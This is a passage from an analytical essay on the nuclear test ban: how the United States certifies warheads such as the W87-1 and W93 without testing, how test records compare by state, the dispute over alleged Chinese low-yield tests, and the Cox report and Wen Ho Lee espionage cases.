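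JASON's doubts still hurt the programme, because its stated purpose was to make testing less likely. According to the Arms Control Association's *After the Reliable Replacement Warhead*, independent reviews could not assure Congress that NNSA could certify the warhead without a test. The idea that the United States was building a "new" nuclear weapon also drew attention away from the administration's planned cuts to the stockpile. Some critics thought the warhead was no longer urgently needed, because the laboratories had recently estimated that plutonium cores would last many decades.

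Both sides in Congress wanted to avoid testing, but they disagreed about whether old or new warheads were more likely to lead back to it. NNSA feared a loss of confidence in old warheads that had drifted from their tested form. Its critics feared that a future government would not trust a warhead that had never been tested. The evidence could not settle the disagreement, because the answer depended on how the laboratories would weigh two uncertainties that neither they nor JASON could yet measure. Congress stopped the new warhead but ordered NNSA to start a research programme called Advanced Certification, citing "significant systemic gaps" that JASON had found in the certification process.

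### The W87-1 and the W93

American officials now take care to link new warheads to past tests. Livermore is designing the W87-1 to replace the W78, an ageing warhead for land-based missiles, and expects the first finished warhead in fiscal year 2033. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) calls it the first modern warhead that will be "100 percent newly manufactured". Defense Daily's *NNSA ‘Diamond-Stamped’ First Plutonium Pit For W87-1 Warhead* describes it as based on a previously tested design.

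The two descriptions are compatible, but rebuilding a tested design with new parts carries some risk, as the shortfall of the remanufactured W68 showed. The laboratories now have much better codes and experiments for investigating such problems, and Miller reports that they pay close attention to increasing margins in new designs. No full nuclear test has checked the better codes or the larger margins.

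The W93, a warhead for submarine missiles, is at an earlier stage. The U.S. Department of Energy (2023) stated that all the W93's key nuclear components would come from designs that the United States had deployed or tested, and that the warhead would need no nuclear test. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which is designing the nuclear package, says the design updates previously tested components with modern manufacturing and advanced materials. It expects the warhead to enter service from the mid-2030s. *U.S. Energy Department to Reshuffle Warhead Budgets* (Shetty, 2025) reports that the department's 2026 budget request speeds up funding for the W93 and gives the W87-1 less than planned.

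When officials defended the W93 at a House hearing, the commander of US Strategic Command repeatedly refused to call it a warhead and preferred "new program of record". He and another official insisted that it would use an existing nuclear package and so would need no test. According to Physics Today, many experts have said that a warhead with new nuclear components would need one. The disagreement is therefore about whether a component still counts as tested once engineers have changed its materials and how they make it.

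Miller places the new designs between a refurbished old warhead and an untested concept. They match earlier weapons in size, weight and yield and stay within what he calls a well-tested "design space", although their physical details could make them count as new. He also lists their development among the risks of the present programme, because the laboratories have had little practice making major changes. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2025) wants to go further, and reported that it was using the results of stockpile stewardship to "expand the envelope" of systems that it could certify without testing.

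France tested a robust type of design in its last test campaign, just before the ban, and based two warheads on it. The United States is looking for designs close enough to those it tested decades ago, and its test record is so large that many useful designs are close to something in it. In both countries, the evidence that the basic concept works comes from nuclear explosions, and simulation extends that evidence to a warhead that has never been detonated.

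NNSA may soon want to go beyond those designs. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production* (2026) reports hints of three novel weapons in a new $100 million "futures program", including an air-delivered one that is probably a modern bunker-buster. Putting a tested nuclear package in a new case would raise few of the difficulties JASON identified. If any of the three weapons needs nuclear parts unlike those in the archive, its designers will face the question Baléras put to his government in 1992, but they will not be able to run a final test campaign unless the United States ends its moratorium.

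## Did the test ban favour states with long test records?

When the nuclear powers stopped testing, the United States had results from 1,054 tests and China had results from 45. The larger record favours American designers only if they can still use it to do something that Chinese designers cannot do with theirs.

### Tests by state

| State | Tests | First | Last | Where counts differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
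| United States | 1,054 | 1945 | 1992 | 1,030 without 24 tests held jointly with Britain |
| Soviet Union | 715 | 1949 | 1990 | Russia has conducted none since, by its own account |
| France | 210 | 1960 | 1996 | Outsiders undercounted until France published totals |
| Britain | 45 | 1952 | 1991 | Includes the 24 joint tests |
| China | 45 | 1964 | 1996 | Some analysts give 47 |
| India | 3 | 1974 | 1998 | India says it exploded six devices |
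| Pakistan | 2 | 1998 | 1998 | Pakistan says it exploded six devices |
| North Korea | 6 | 2006 | 2017 | None |

The American figure is the Department of Energy's, and the others match the Arms Control Association's tally. The association counts the joint tests only under Britain, so its American figure is 1,030. With that figure, the column adds up to 2,056, the world total Giacomo reports in *Trump Says U.S. Will Resume Nuclear Testing*. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation puts the American total at 1,032, which may be the 1,030 tests plus the two bombs dropped on Japan. India and Pakistan have low totals partly because the tally counts devices exploded almost together at one site as one test.

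By any of these counts, the United States and the Soviet Union conducted about 85 per cent of all tests. The United States conducted about three tests for every two Soviet ones, but 23 for every Chinese one, so the argument about the ban is mostly about China.

### Who would learn most from the next test?

Chinese weapon scientists complained about this lead long before American analysts began to defend it. Kulacki (2025), in *China Has the Most to Gain from New Nuclear Tests*, recalls a talk he heard in 2002 at a Beijing institute that helps maintain China's warheads. The speaker, who had played a key role in Chinese testing, told his colleagues that the two superpowers had negotiated the test ban to lock in their advantage over China, not for moral or environmental reasons.

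American analysts now describe the effect in similar terms, whatever they think of the motive. The Week's *Should the US resume nuclear testing?* quotes Heather Williams of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who describes an "asymmetry in test data" that has annoyed officials in Beijing. She expects China to gain the most if testing resumes. In *Trump Has an Out on Nuclear Testing. He Should Take It*, Acton (2025) writes that American scientists almost certainly understand weapon physics better than their Russian and Chinese counterparts, and that full-yield tests would let Russia and China catch up. Goodman and Mallin, two former US officials, wrote in the Foreign Service Journal in 2026 that they think the United States has the least to gain from renewed testing of any nuclear-armed state.

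These American writers all oppose new American tests, and the argument helps their case because it gives people who want a strong arsenal a reason to support the moratorium. The Chinese scientist had the opposite interest and described the same advantage, which makes the claim more credible. But Kulacki is recalling one man's opinion 23 years later.

Kulacki thinks that China would gain most from further testing because a country learns less from each new test than from the one before. As a rough model, suppose every test were an independent measurement of the same unknown quantity. The uncertainty would then be proportional to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of tests. Ten more tests would take China from 45 to 55 and cut its uncertainty by about 10 per cent. Ten more would take the United States from 1,054 to 1,064 and cut its uncertainty by about half of one per cent.

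Under the model, a lead of 23 to one in tests would also give a lead of only about 4.8 to one in knowledge, the square root of 1,054/45. In practice, tests are not repeated measurements of one thing. The first test of a new kind of device can teach far more than the tenth test of an old one, so the benefit depends on what a state chooses to test, and China has more kinds of device left to try than the United States.

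The Americans probably also learned more from each test. *Resumed U.S. Nuclear Testing?*, an article from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation, describes a 1988 visit by American officials to the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, where the Soviets showed them a test shaft about three feet wide. A member of the team from Nevada remarked that American shafts were typically eight to ten feet wide, which left more room above the device for instruments. Shafts that wide have roughly 7 to 11 times the cross-section of the Soviet one. The French shafts at Mururoa, in the Pacific, were two metres (about six and a half feet) wide, according to a 1989 count of French tests by Burrows, Norris and colleagues for the Natural Resources Defense Council.

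Shaft width is only a crude guide to data quality, and the American visitors described only one Soviet shaft. Brandon Williams, who runs the US weapons programme, told senators in 2025 that the United States had "collected more data than anyone else". Neither the visitors' description nor Williams's statement shows how good China's instruments were.

### The last tests before the ban

Governments' behaviour when they expected a ban is better evidence of how much they valued test data, because tests were expensive and unpopular. France fired its last six devices in 1995 and 1996, although nearly all the Pacific nations had long opposed its testing there. According to *30 years later* (2026), an article by IPPNW, an international doctors' movement against nuclear weapons, France and China both announced final tests while states were negotiating the treaty.

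China stopped testing last. Its existing warheads were too large and heavy for the road-mobile intercontinental missile it was developing, and Kulacki writes that the designers needed more time to finish testing a smaller, lighter one. The missile that carries this warhead became the backbone of the Chinese nuclear force, and he says it still is. China declared a moratorium after the test series ended and signed the treaty two months later.

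The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 had put France in a similar position. It allowed only underground tests, and President Charles de Gaulle refused to join it. Burrows and colleagues cite Bertrand Goldschmidt, who had handled international relations at CEA, as saying that French weapons were not yet advanced enough for the tests to move underground. France therefore went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974, eleven years after the states with longer records had agreed to stop.

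In both cases, the states that had tested less asked for more time, as one would expect if a ban favours whoever is ahead when it begins. But France and China stopped once they had completed a few particular tests, without trying to match the American total. They would have had little reason to sign if they had thought they needed a thousand tests, so they apparently judged that a much smaller record was enough for the warheads they meant to build next.

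The United States did not act as if it were sure the ban favoured it. When the Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, the laboratories had a long test record but had not yet proved that they could use it in place of new explosions.

### How much of the American record still matters?

Comparing total test counts exaggerates the American lead, because many American tests have little to do with the warheads the United States relies on today. Excluding tests of weapon effects, safety and peaceful uses makes only a modest difference. The remaining 890 weapons-related explosions are still about 20 for every Chinese test, even if all 45 of China's tests served weapon design.

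A larger reduction comes from excluding tests of designs that the United States no longer uses. Burrows and colleagues estimated that each modern type of American warhead needed six to eight tests. The present stockpile contains about seven types, so on this estimate developing them took roughly 42 to 56 tests. That is about a twentieth of the American total and close to China's total.

China's position is weaker than this comparison suggests. Its 45 tests date back to its first bomb in 1964, so only some can concern the warheads it deploys now. American laboratories can also check one simulation code against every test in a broad category of warheads, not just the six to eight tests of a single type.

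The same 1989 estimate gives France about 20 tests for each type of warhead in its arsenal, about three times the American figure, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Burrows and colleagues divided all 172 French tests up to the end of 1988 by the number of weapon types, so the French figure includes the country's first experiments. The American figure covers only modern types, which designers developed after learning from hundreds of earlier tests. A long test record seems to have reduced the number of tests each new warhead needed, because the designers were more experienced.

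The remaining 1,000 or so American tests matter more for designing new warheads than for maintaining existing ones. Suppose two states each have a deployed warhead that they tested seven times, but one has tested 50 families of designs and the other only three. If each state wants only to keep its warhead working, the two have nearly the same direct evidence. If each wants a new warhead for a new missile, the first can search 50 families for a tested device close to what it needs, while the second can search only three. The first state's tests of abandoned designs, which contribute little to maintenance, are then a large part of its advantage.

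The United States is using its test record in this way for its planned W93 warhead. Acton writes that the country could base new warhead designs on previous tests, though he leaves open whether that would be wise.

### China's growing arsenal

The ban has not limited the number of China's warheads. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, estimates that China has about 600, with more in production. Goodman and Mallin estimate that the stockpile is growing by roughly a hundred a year. At that rate, China would need about six years to build a stockpile of its present size, and it last tested a weapon thirty years ago.

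A state that has tested a design can build as many copies as its factories and supply of nuclear material allow. Copying carries some risk, as the United States found when the remanufactured W68 gave a lower yield than its designers had predicted. China cannot explode one of its new warheads to check that it matches the tested version without breaking its moratorium, but this risk has evidently not deterred it from making copies.

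The ban is more likely to limit the kinds of warhead that China can build. Arms Control Association (2025) argues that a country cannot confidently develop more advanced types without explosive tests. The CISAC article suggests that China would use new tests to develop lighter and more sophisticated warheads for its missiles. A missile can lift only a limited weight, so one that can carry two warheads could carry four of half the weight. Halving a warhead's weight while keeping its yield usually means giving up some margin, and a code is least reliable for such designs when it lacks closely related test results.

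Outsiders don't know how much this limit constrains designers in practice. Kulacki, who stresses how much China could learn from tests, also thinks that both countries may now be advanced enough to develop reliable new designs without them. France did so after testing the principle of its robust designs in its last campaign. China's total of 45 tests doesn't show whether its final series explored a range of small warheads or tested only the one for the road-mobile missile. If it explored a range, China's designers may have all the starting points they need, but if it tested only one, they have far fewer.

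China has not ratified the treaty, so it could leave with little legal difficulty. Yet it has announced no test since 1996, even while enlarging its arsenal quickly. Its leaders may think their present designs are good enough, or that the drawbacks of testing again would outweigh what they would learn, particularly if the United States also resumed testing.

### Does everyone observe the same ban?

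The argument so far depends on every state having stopped testing. If Russia and China have kept testing secretly while the United States has not, their records have grown and the American advantage has shrunk. Mark Schneider, a former Pentagon official who opposes reliance on stewardship, believes President Trump is right that adversaries have been testing.

Part of the dispute concerns what counts as a test. According to the Deep Cuts Commission, a group of American, Russian and German arms control specialists, the treaty's negotiators agreed that it prohibits any "self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction". Subcritical experiments stop just short of such a reaction, so the treaty allows them. An experiment that goes slightly further is supercritical, and the treaty forbids it even if it releases almost no energy. Acton compares a subcritical experiment to a match that sparks when struck,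 and a supercritical one to a match that briefly catches. Both kinds use similar, perhaps identical, equipment, so an outsider who detects an experiment may be unable to tell which kind it was.

According to a 2026 Hoover Institution analysis, Russia and China both say they observe a testing moratorium but do not specify what they count as a nuclear test. The United States refrains from any test above zero yield. All three governments could therefore sincerely claim to keep their moratoria while the United States followed a stricter rule.

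For years the US State Department has reported that some of Russia's activities did not meet the zero-yield standard, but it had expressed only concerns about China, mainly over secrecy at the Lop Nur test site. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior official at the department, said that China had conducted tests that produced a nuclear yield, including one on 22 June 2020. Christopher Yeaw, another senior official, then said that a seismic station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event, and that there was "very little possibility" it was anything but an explosion.

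The station belongs to the test-ban treaty organisation's network. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation, replied the same day that the network had detected two very small events, far below the size at which it can identify a nuclear test, and that these data alone could not establish the cause. Data from other civilian networks are also inconclusive, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). Yeaw may have had secret information that Floyd lacked, so the two statements do not necessarily conflict.

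American officials also said that China had tried to hide the test by decoupling, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*. Decoupling means exploding a device in a large underground cavity so that less of the shock passes into the rock. Yeaw estimated the yield at ten tons if the test was not decoupled, and higher if it was. The method in a 2012 National Academies report gives about 20 tons for the same signal without decoupling. If a cavity had weakened the signal tenfold, the true yield would be 100 to 200 tons.

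Small explosions have escaped notice before. The totals France published in 1985 included five underground tests between 1975 and 1981 that no outside source had detected. Monitoring is far better today, but inspectors cannot visit a suspicious site until the treaty enters into force.

### What very small tests can teach

The value of a secret test depends on its yield. The table gives the National Academies committee's 2012 judgements of what states could gain at different yields, as the Hoover analysis and Acton report them.

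| Yield, in TNT equivalent | What a state could gain |
|---|---|
| Up to about 2 kilograms | Some help to Russia in maintaining or modernising its stockpile, little to the United States, and unclear for China |
| 1 to 100 tons | Partly validated design codes, modernised arsenals and new low-yield weapons |
| Several tests of many kilotons | New strategic weapons outside the range of earlier tests |

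The 2-kilogram figure is the Hoover analysis's own estimate for supercritical experiments. The alleged Chinese yield of ten tons is 5,000 times as large.

The accusations against Russia and China therefore have different consequences. If Russia has been running supercritical experiments of a few kilograms or less, it may find its warheads somewhat easier to maintain. The committee thought it unlikely that such experiments would let Russia develop strategic weapons beyond its test experience. It judged their usefulness partly from Russia's long history of conducting them. This suggests that very small tests mostly help a state that already has a long test record, because its scientists can compare the results with those of many earlier explosions. Acton concludes that China, with less experience, is even less able to benefit from them.

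If the event of June 2020 was a nuclear test, it belongs in the second row. China may then have learned something useful about its simulation codes, a gain the United States has chosen to forgo. The public evidence for a test is a single small seismic signal, which American officials interpret using data they have not released.

Even then, the committee's judgement implies that the American lead in strategic designs would remain. A state that wanted a type of strategic warhead outside its experience would need several much larger explosions, which are much harder to hide. The judgement is 14 years old, and codes and computers have improved a great deal since. A better code might let a designer learn more from a small explosion than the committee assumed, though it might also reduce the need for one.

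The United States would gain little by matching the lowest-yield experiments. The committee thought them of limited value for the American stockpile compared with the tools of stewardship. Jill Hruby, a former head of the weapons programme, accepts that they would provide more information but thinks stewardship does not need them.

### The dispute since October 2025

No explosive nuclear test is known to have taken place since President Trump's announcement in October 2025. As of early December 2026, the most recent confirmed test was North Korea's in September 2017. Spaulding (2026) calculated in *The Nuclear Testing Moratorium Passes a Milestone* that on 14 January 2026 the world had gone longer without a nuclear explosion than at any time since the Trinity test.

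Trump made the announcement on social media, citing other countries' "testing programs". Russia had just tested a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an underwater drone, both designed to carry warheads, but neither test involved a nuclear explosion. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, spoke of "resuming testing", while the energy secretary, Chris Wright, described tests of a weapon's other parts, without a nuclear explosion. On 31 October the United States cast the only vote against an annual United Nations resolution supporting the moratorium. It had never voted against the resolution before, according to the Arms Control Association.

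Russia responded within days. Africanews (2025) reported that President Vladimir Putin told officials to draft proposals for possibly starting test preparations. He added that Russia would test only if the United States did so first.

The American position became more specific in February 2026, when Yeaw told an audience in Washington that the United States was ready to carry out low-yield tests to match those it attributed to Russia and China, as AFP's *US ready to carry out low-yield nuclear tests* (2026) reported. He left the decision to the president. An "equal" American test might release as much energy as two kilograms of TNT if officials took supercritical experiments as the standard, but it would release as much as ten tons or more if they took the June 2020 event.

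The administration justifies testing as a matter of equality with rivals. According to the Hoover analysis, no US official has claimed that the country needs tests for technical reasons, and the laboratories completed their latest annual certification five weeks before Trump's announcement. Some supporters outside government do make a technical case. The editors of National Review, quoted in The Week, think the next generation of weapons would be stronger if the country tested them. That is plausible for a new design, and the moratorium's defenders want to deny China the same benefit.

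If full nuclear tests resumed, the United States might not be the first to test. The Biden administration aimed to be able to conduct an underground test within 36 months of a decision. Acton thinks preparations would take one to three years, and that Russia, China or North Korea might test before the Americans were ready. He also expects a Chinese test to lead almost inevitably to an Indian one, and an Indian test to a Pakistani one. All of these states would be adding to shorter test records than the American one.

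Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, who opposes testing, said that by September 2026 the administration had taken no active steps that year towards an explosive test, and he believed the White House was still exploring its options. RT's *Захарова* (2026) reported on 24 September that Russia's foreign ministry had called Trump's order a direct threat to the moratorium and said Russia was still observing its own.

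Six days later the United States set off a large underground chemical explosion in Nevada. NNSA (2026) announced that the experiment would improve the country's ability to detect low-yield nuclear tests. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, connected the experiment with the kind of concealed testing that American officials attribute to China.

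Inspections and better detection would help to settle whether other states are cheating. In an interview with the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026), Floyd described an exercise then under way in Namibia, where about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, were rehearsing the inspection of a suspected nuclear test site.

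Governments could also open their test sites to one another without waiting for the treaty. In 2023 Hruby proposed that the United States, Russia and China monitor each other's subcritical experiments with radiation detectors, which would reveal whether a chain reaction had begun. Atwood and Winkie reported in October 2026, in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, that the Trump administration was pressing China to agree to such visits. The Hoover analysis favours Hruby's approach partly because it would preserve the American advantage in test experience. Chinese officials can see this too, and those who share the view of the scientist whom Kulacki heard in 2002 have a reason to ask for something in return.

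## Can a state with few tests borrow the data or do without it?

Britain has conducted 45 nuclear tests, the same number as China, and has kept nuclear warheads in service since its last test in 1991. The United States shares weapons information with Britain under a 1958 agreement, so Britain can draw on more than its own results. China has no such arrangement, and a committee of the US Congress accused it in 1999 of stealing similar information. India announced in 1998 that a few explosions had given it enough data to move towards simulation.

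### What Britain receives from the United States

British scientists helped to design the first atomic bombs at Los Alamos, but Congress ended the collaboration in 1946. Britain then worked alone, exploding an atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. In 1958 Congress changed the law so that the president could share design information with allies that had already made substantial progress on their own nuclear weapons. The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement that July, so Britain got access to American work only after it had developed its own atomic and hydrogen bombs.

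Under the agreement, each government may pass classified weapons information to the other when it judges that this will improve the other's ability to design, develop and make weapons. Neither has a right to the other's archive, and neither publishes a list of what it has shared, so outsiders do not know how many American test results British designers have seen.

Some of the cooperation is public. From 1962 Britain conducted all its nuclear tests in Nevada, jointly with the United States. British scientists also ran subcritical experiments there with the Americans in 2002 and 2006. The two navies draw their Trident missiles from a common pool, and Britain buys some non-nuclear warhead parts from the United States. The British government says Britain designed and made the warhead, but outside analysts have long thought it closely resembles the American W76. If they are right, the American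 tests of the W76 are also evidence about the British warhead.

The Atomic Weapons Establishment at Aldermaston maintains Britain's warheads with the same combination of codes, laboratory experiments and old test data that the Americans use. It has its own high-powered laser, Orion, for studying matter at extreme temperatures and pressures. Under a 2010 treaty, Britain shares a site with France where each country takes X-ray images of its own mock primaries. Britain is developing its next warhead in parallel with the American W93. Because it ratified the test ban treaty in 1998, it has to certify that warhead without exploding it.

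Britain is poor evidence that 45 tests are enough, because its designers can compare their calculations with those of an American laboratory that has a much longer test record and may be working on a similar device. But Britain then depends on the United States, which has cut off nuclear cooperation before. In 2024 the two governments removed the remaining expiry date from their Mutual Defence Agreement, parts of which they had needed to renew about every ten years.

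### The Cox report

In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a Republican, to investigate whether American companies and laboratories had transferred sensitive technology to China. According to the Congressional Research Service, the committee's five Republicans and four Democrats unanimously adopted a classified report in December 1998, and a public version came out on 25 May 1999.

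The public version of the committee's report, available on the US government's govinfo site, accused China of stealing classified information on seven American warheads, including the W88, a compact warhead for submarine missiles and the most sophisticated in the arsenal. The committee reasoned partly that China's 45 tests were too few for it to have developed advanced warheads by itself.

The main public evidence was an official Chinese document, marked secret, that contained design information on the W88. Someone gave it to the CIA unasked in 1995. The CIA later concluded that Chinese intelligence had sent the person, but its analysts still judged that the document contained American design information.

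The committee was less definite about codes, writing that China "may have" acquired classified weapons codes. It added that the Department of Energy had reported the acquisition of three named programs. By the committee's description, two of these calculate how radiation penetrates equipment and human bodies and the third converts data between them, so none calculates the explosion of a warhead.

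It was more concerned about what China might take next. It judged that China had probably built only "a very modest complement of codes" from its own tests and would therefore want the older American "legacy" codes, such as those Los Alamos used to design the W88. Those codes could supply information about how advanced weapons perform that China had run too few tests to gather.

### Why a code and its data are worth more together

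In the report's overview, which CBS News published, the committee wrote that the usefulness of computer modelling depends on the amount of test data, the available computing capacity and the expertise of the programmers. The invented families of devices show why a thief would want the test data along with the code. In family A, every test gave 80 per cent of the yield that the code had calculated. Suppose the code gives a yield of 150 for A4, a new device in that family. A thief who also had the test data would know to expect about 120.

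| What the thief has | Prediction for A4 | Prediction for B1 |
|---|---|---|
| The code alone | 150 | 100 |
| The results of A1 to A3 alone | No calculation possible | No calculation possible |
| Both | 120 | 80 |
| What a test would show | 120, if the factor still holds | 60 |

A thief who steals only the code gets a wrong answer and no warning that it is wrong. The test results alone describe only three devices. With both, the thief can work out the factor of 0.8 and predict A4 correctly, but will still be wrong about B1, whose family the stolen tests don't cover.

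A legacy code contains many such corrections, so anyone who copies the code also copies part of the test record in condensed form. The committee thought this made the codes valuable to China, while critics saw it as a limitation.

In *The Cox Committee Report*, an assessment from Stanford University, Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999) accepted that stolen codes and data could speed up China's work, but reported the opinion of American designers that codes alone would not be enough to put a new design into service, especially without nuclear tests. They wrote that weapons codes are incomplete, specialised to the people who use them, and full of numbers taken from experiment that are valid only for limited purposes. The assessment's editor, Michael May, had directed Livermore, one of the laboratories that the committee accused of poor security, but the point about the codes matches what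 the National Academies have said about calibrated methods.

The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. The committee itself thought China would have considerable technical difficulty making an exact replica of the W88 and would more likely use elements of the design in its own warheads. American corrections would fit a replica best and would be less reliable for a Chinese warhead that borrowed a few American features, just as the factor from family A fails for B1.

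The date of any theft would also matter. Until its last test in 1996, China could have run an American code on a Chinese device, exploded the device and adjusted the code to match the result. A code stolen later would have contained corrections based on American tests, and China could have replaced them only by using the results of its 45 past tests.

### What anyone proved

The Carnegie Endowment (1999) objected that the committee's most dramatic claims went beyond the joint assessment of the US intelligence agencies and the findings of an independent panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah. The committee began examining Chinese espionage only on 21 October 1998 and finished hearing testimony on it on 15 November.

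In April 1999 the intelligence agencies issued their own assessment of the damage, after review by the Jeremiah panel. Johnston and colleagues quote the agencies as saying that they did not know whether China had acquired any weapon design documents or blueprints. The agencies also could not determine how much of China's progress came from espionage, how much from published papers and contact with foreign scientists, and how much from its own work, which by then included about 35 years of weapon design.

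One case did end in a conviction for passing weapons research to China. Peter Lee, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, pleaded guilty in December 1997 to giving Chinese scientists classified information during a 1985 visit. He had explained how to use lasers to set off tiny fusion explosions, the kind of experiment the National Ignition Facility now carries out. The judge sentenced him to a year in a halfway house, a fine and community service. The information would have helped China study fusion in the laboratory, but it was neither a weapons code nor a test result.

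### The Wen Ho Lee case

The Cox committee also described an unnamed suspect in the W88 inquiry. Until December 1998, more than three years after investigators first suspected him, he stayed in the Los Alamos division that handled warhead designs and codes. News reports soon identified him as Wen Ho Lee, a code specialist (no relation to Peter Lee). Los Alamos fired him in March 1999. Investigators then found that he had moved weapons files from the classified part of the laboratory's network to the unclassified part and copied many of them onto portable tapes. The committee had already warned that the laboratories had no procedures to prevent or detect such transfers.

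Prosecutors described three kinds of file: source codes for simulating a weapon, input files describing the geometry of particular warheads, and data files that included nuclear test measurements and the properties of weapon materials. Together they would have given a recipient a simulation code, warhead designs to run through it and test results to check it against.

Stephen Younger, who ran the nuclear weapons programme at Los Alamos, testified in December 1999 that this combination could change the global strategic balance if it reached the wrong hands and the recipient had someone who knew how to use the files. John Richter, a veteran Los Alamos designer, later testified for the defence that nearly all the information was already public. Both men may have had a point, because most of the physics in a weapons code is in textbooks, but the numbers that designers took from tests are not.

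A grand jury indicted Lee on 59 counts of mishandling classified information. Prosecutors never charged him with giving anything to China or any other country. He spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement, before pleading guilty to one count in September 2000. The government dropped the other 58, and the judge apologised to him.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *China*, the FBI widened its inquiry beyond Los Alamos in April 1999, and in 2000 it turned to missile secrets and the Defense Department. Some of Lee's tapes were never found, and he said he had thrown them away.

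Lee copied codes and test data, and for years nobody noticed. No public evidence shows that a foreign state obtained them. But a thousand nuclear tests took 47 years and a great deal of money, and one employee could copy much of what a designer needs from them onto a handful of tapes. Test data therefore gives a state an exclusive advantage only as long as the state protects it.

### India's five explosions

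India exploded five devices in the Rajasthan desert on 11 and 13 May 1998. On the first day the government announced that the tests had provided a valuable database for designing weapons of different yields. It expected them to lead to a sound ability to simulate weapons on computers, with subcritical experiments if necessary. India then declared a moratorium.

The claim depended heavily on one device, which officials described as thermonuclear, with a yield of about 45 kilotons. In August 2009 K. Santhanam, who had coordinated test site preparations for India's defence research organisation, said publicly that the device's yield had been well below that figure. He concluded that India should not sign the test ban treaty because it might need more tests.

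Foreign seismologists had already doubted the figure in 1998, when they estimated that the three devices fired on 11 May released roughly 10 to 20 kilotons altogether. The official total was nearly 60. Seismic estimates are uncertain because the strength of the signal depends on the local rock, and in this case the three devices also went off almost simultaneously, so their signals overlapped.

Anil Kakodkar, who headed India's Atomic Energy Commission, and Rajagopala Chidambaram, who had headed it in 1998, rejected Santhanam's account. They said that radiochemical analysis of debris from the site had confirmed the design yield, and that the defence organisation's instruments had not worked properly. The atomic energy establishment was defending a device it had designed, while Santhanam, who worked for a different organisation, was arguing for a policy. The government did not release enough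 of the radiochemical data for outsiders to settle the dispute.

The dispute matters because one wrong yield can distort a short test record. Suppose, for illustration, that a code predicted 45 kilotons and the device produced 20, but the designers recorded 45. They would see no need for a correction factor, and the code would overstate the yield of the next similar device by a factor of 2.25. An American designer with forty related tests would probably notice that one did not fit, but India has a single thermonuclear test, so its designers have nothing to compare it with. If Santhanam was right, they have data from a partial failure, which is useful for finding out what went wrong but is a weak basis for certifying a larger weapon.

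### Weapons built without a full test

South Africa built six nuclear devices during the 1970s and 1980s with no known full test, then dismantled them and revealed the programme in 1993. Its designers used the simplest kind of weapon, the same general type as the Hiroshima bomb, which the United States had not tested before dropping it. Dennis notes in *The Less Apparent Component*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal, that the Americans lacked the material for a second bomb of that type before January 1946.

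A bomb of this type tolerates error because it is heavy and inefficient. An American source quoted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996) calls much of the physics of basic, physically larger weapons "quite forgiving". Such a device still explodes if it performs somewhat worse than its designers predicted.

A compact thermonuclear warhead is much less tolerant of error, because a weak primary may fail to ignite the secondary. The W80's failure in the cold shows that even experienced designers could misjudge whether a primary would be strong enough.

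Iraq's experience before 1991 illustrates how hard it is to move beyond the simple designs. Its scientists probably wanted a weapon light enough for a Scud missile. International inspectors found that the Iraqi design was much closer to an accidental chain reaction than Western experts thought wise, and one said he would not like to be near it if it fell off a desk.

South Africa's success is also unproven, because it never exploded any of its devices. The only evidence that they would have worked is the judgement of their builders and the general reliability of the type. That may be enough for a government that mainly wants others to believe it has a bomb, but one that wants several light warheads on each missile needs much stronger evidence.

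### What a copy leaves out

Younger's condition, that a thief would need someone who knew how to use the files, concerns a kind of knowledge that sociologists had described four years earlier. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) distinguishes explicit knowledge from tacit knowledge. People can write explicit knowledge down in words, equations or computer files, and others can copy it. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people have not put into words, and perhaps cannot, such as how to ride a bicycle. Learners acquire it by practice, usually alongside someone who already has it.

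A state with the right documents should be able to repeat another state's work quickly if weapon design needs only explicit knowledge, but if design also needs tacit knowledge, the state will have to rediscover much of that knowledge itself. The table gives the dates that MacKenzie and Spinardi collected for the first five nuclear powers.

| State | Programme began | First atomic test | Years taken | First thermonuclear test | Further years |
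|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | 1952 | 7 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | 1953 | 4 |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | 1957 | 5 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | 1968 | 8 |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | 1967 | 3 |

No later state built an atomic bomb faster than the United States did, even though two of them were trying to copy the American bomb. The Soviet Union had a detailed diagram and description of it from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who was a Soviet spy. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, recalled that his scientists still had to do all the same calculations and experiments. When he asked for 70 people, officials wondered why he needed so many, but he turned out to need many times that number.

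More than twenty British scientists, including Fuchs, had served at Los Alamos, and they wrote a manual from memory to avoid repeating the American work. The research establishment the British had planned in 1944 for fewer than 400 people had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff by 1952, over 1,000 of them working on the weapon. Much of the programme's trouble came from engineering and manufacture, in which few of the former Los Alamos scientists had been involved.

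The comparison between these two programmes fits the theory poorly. The British had people with direct experience, including Fuchs until his arrest in 1950, while the Soviets had only his documents, yet the British took a year longer. Britain had less money and its government gave the project lower priority, so experience may still have helped, but the dates show that other things affected the pace at least as much.

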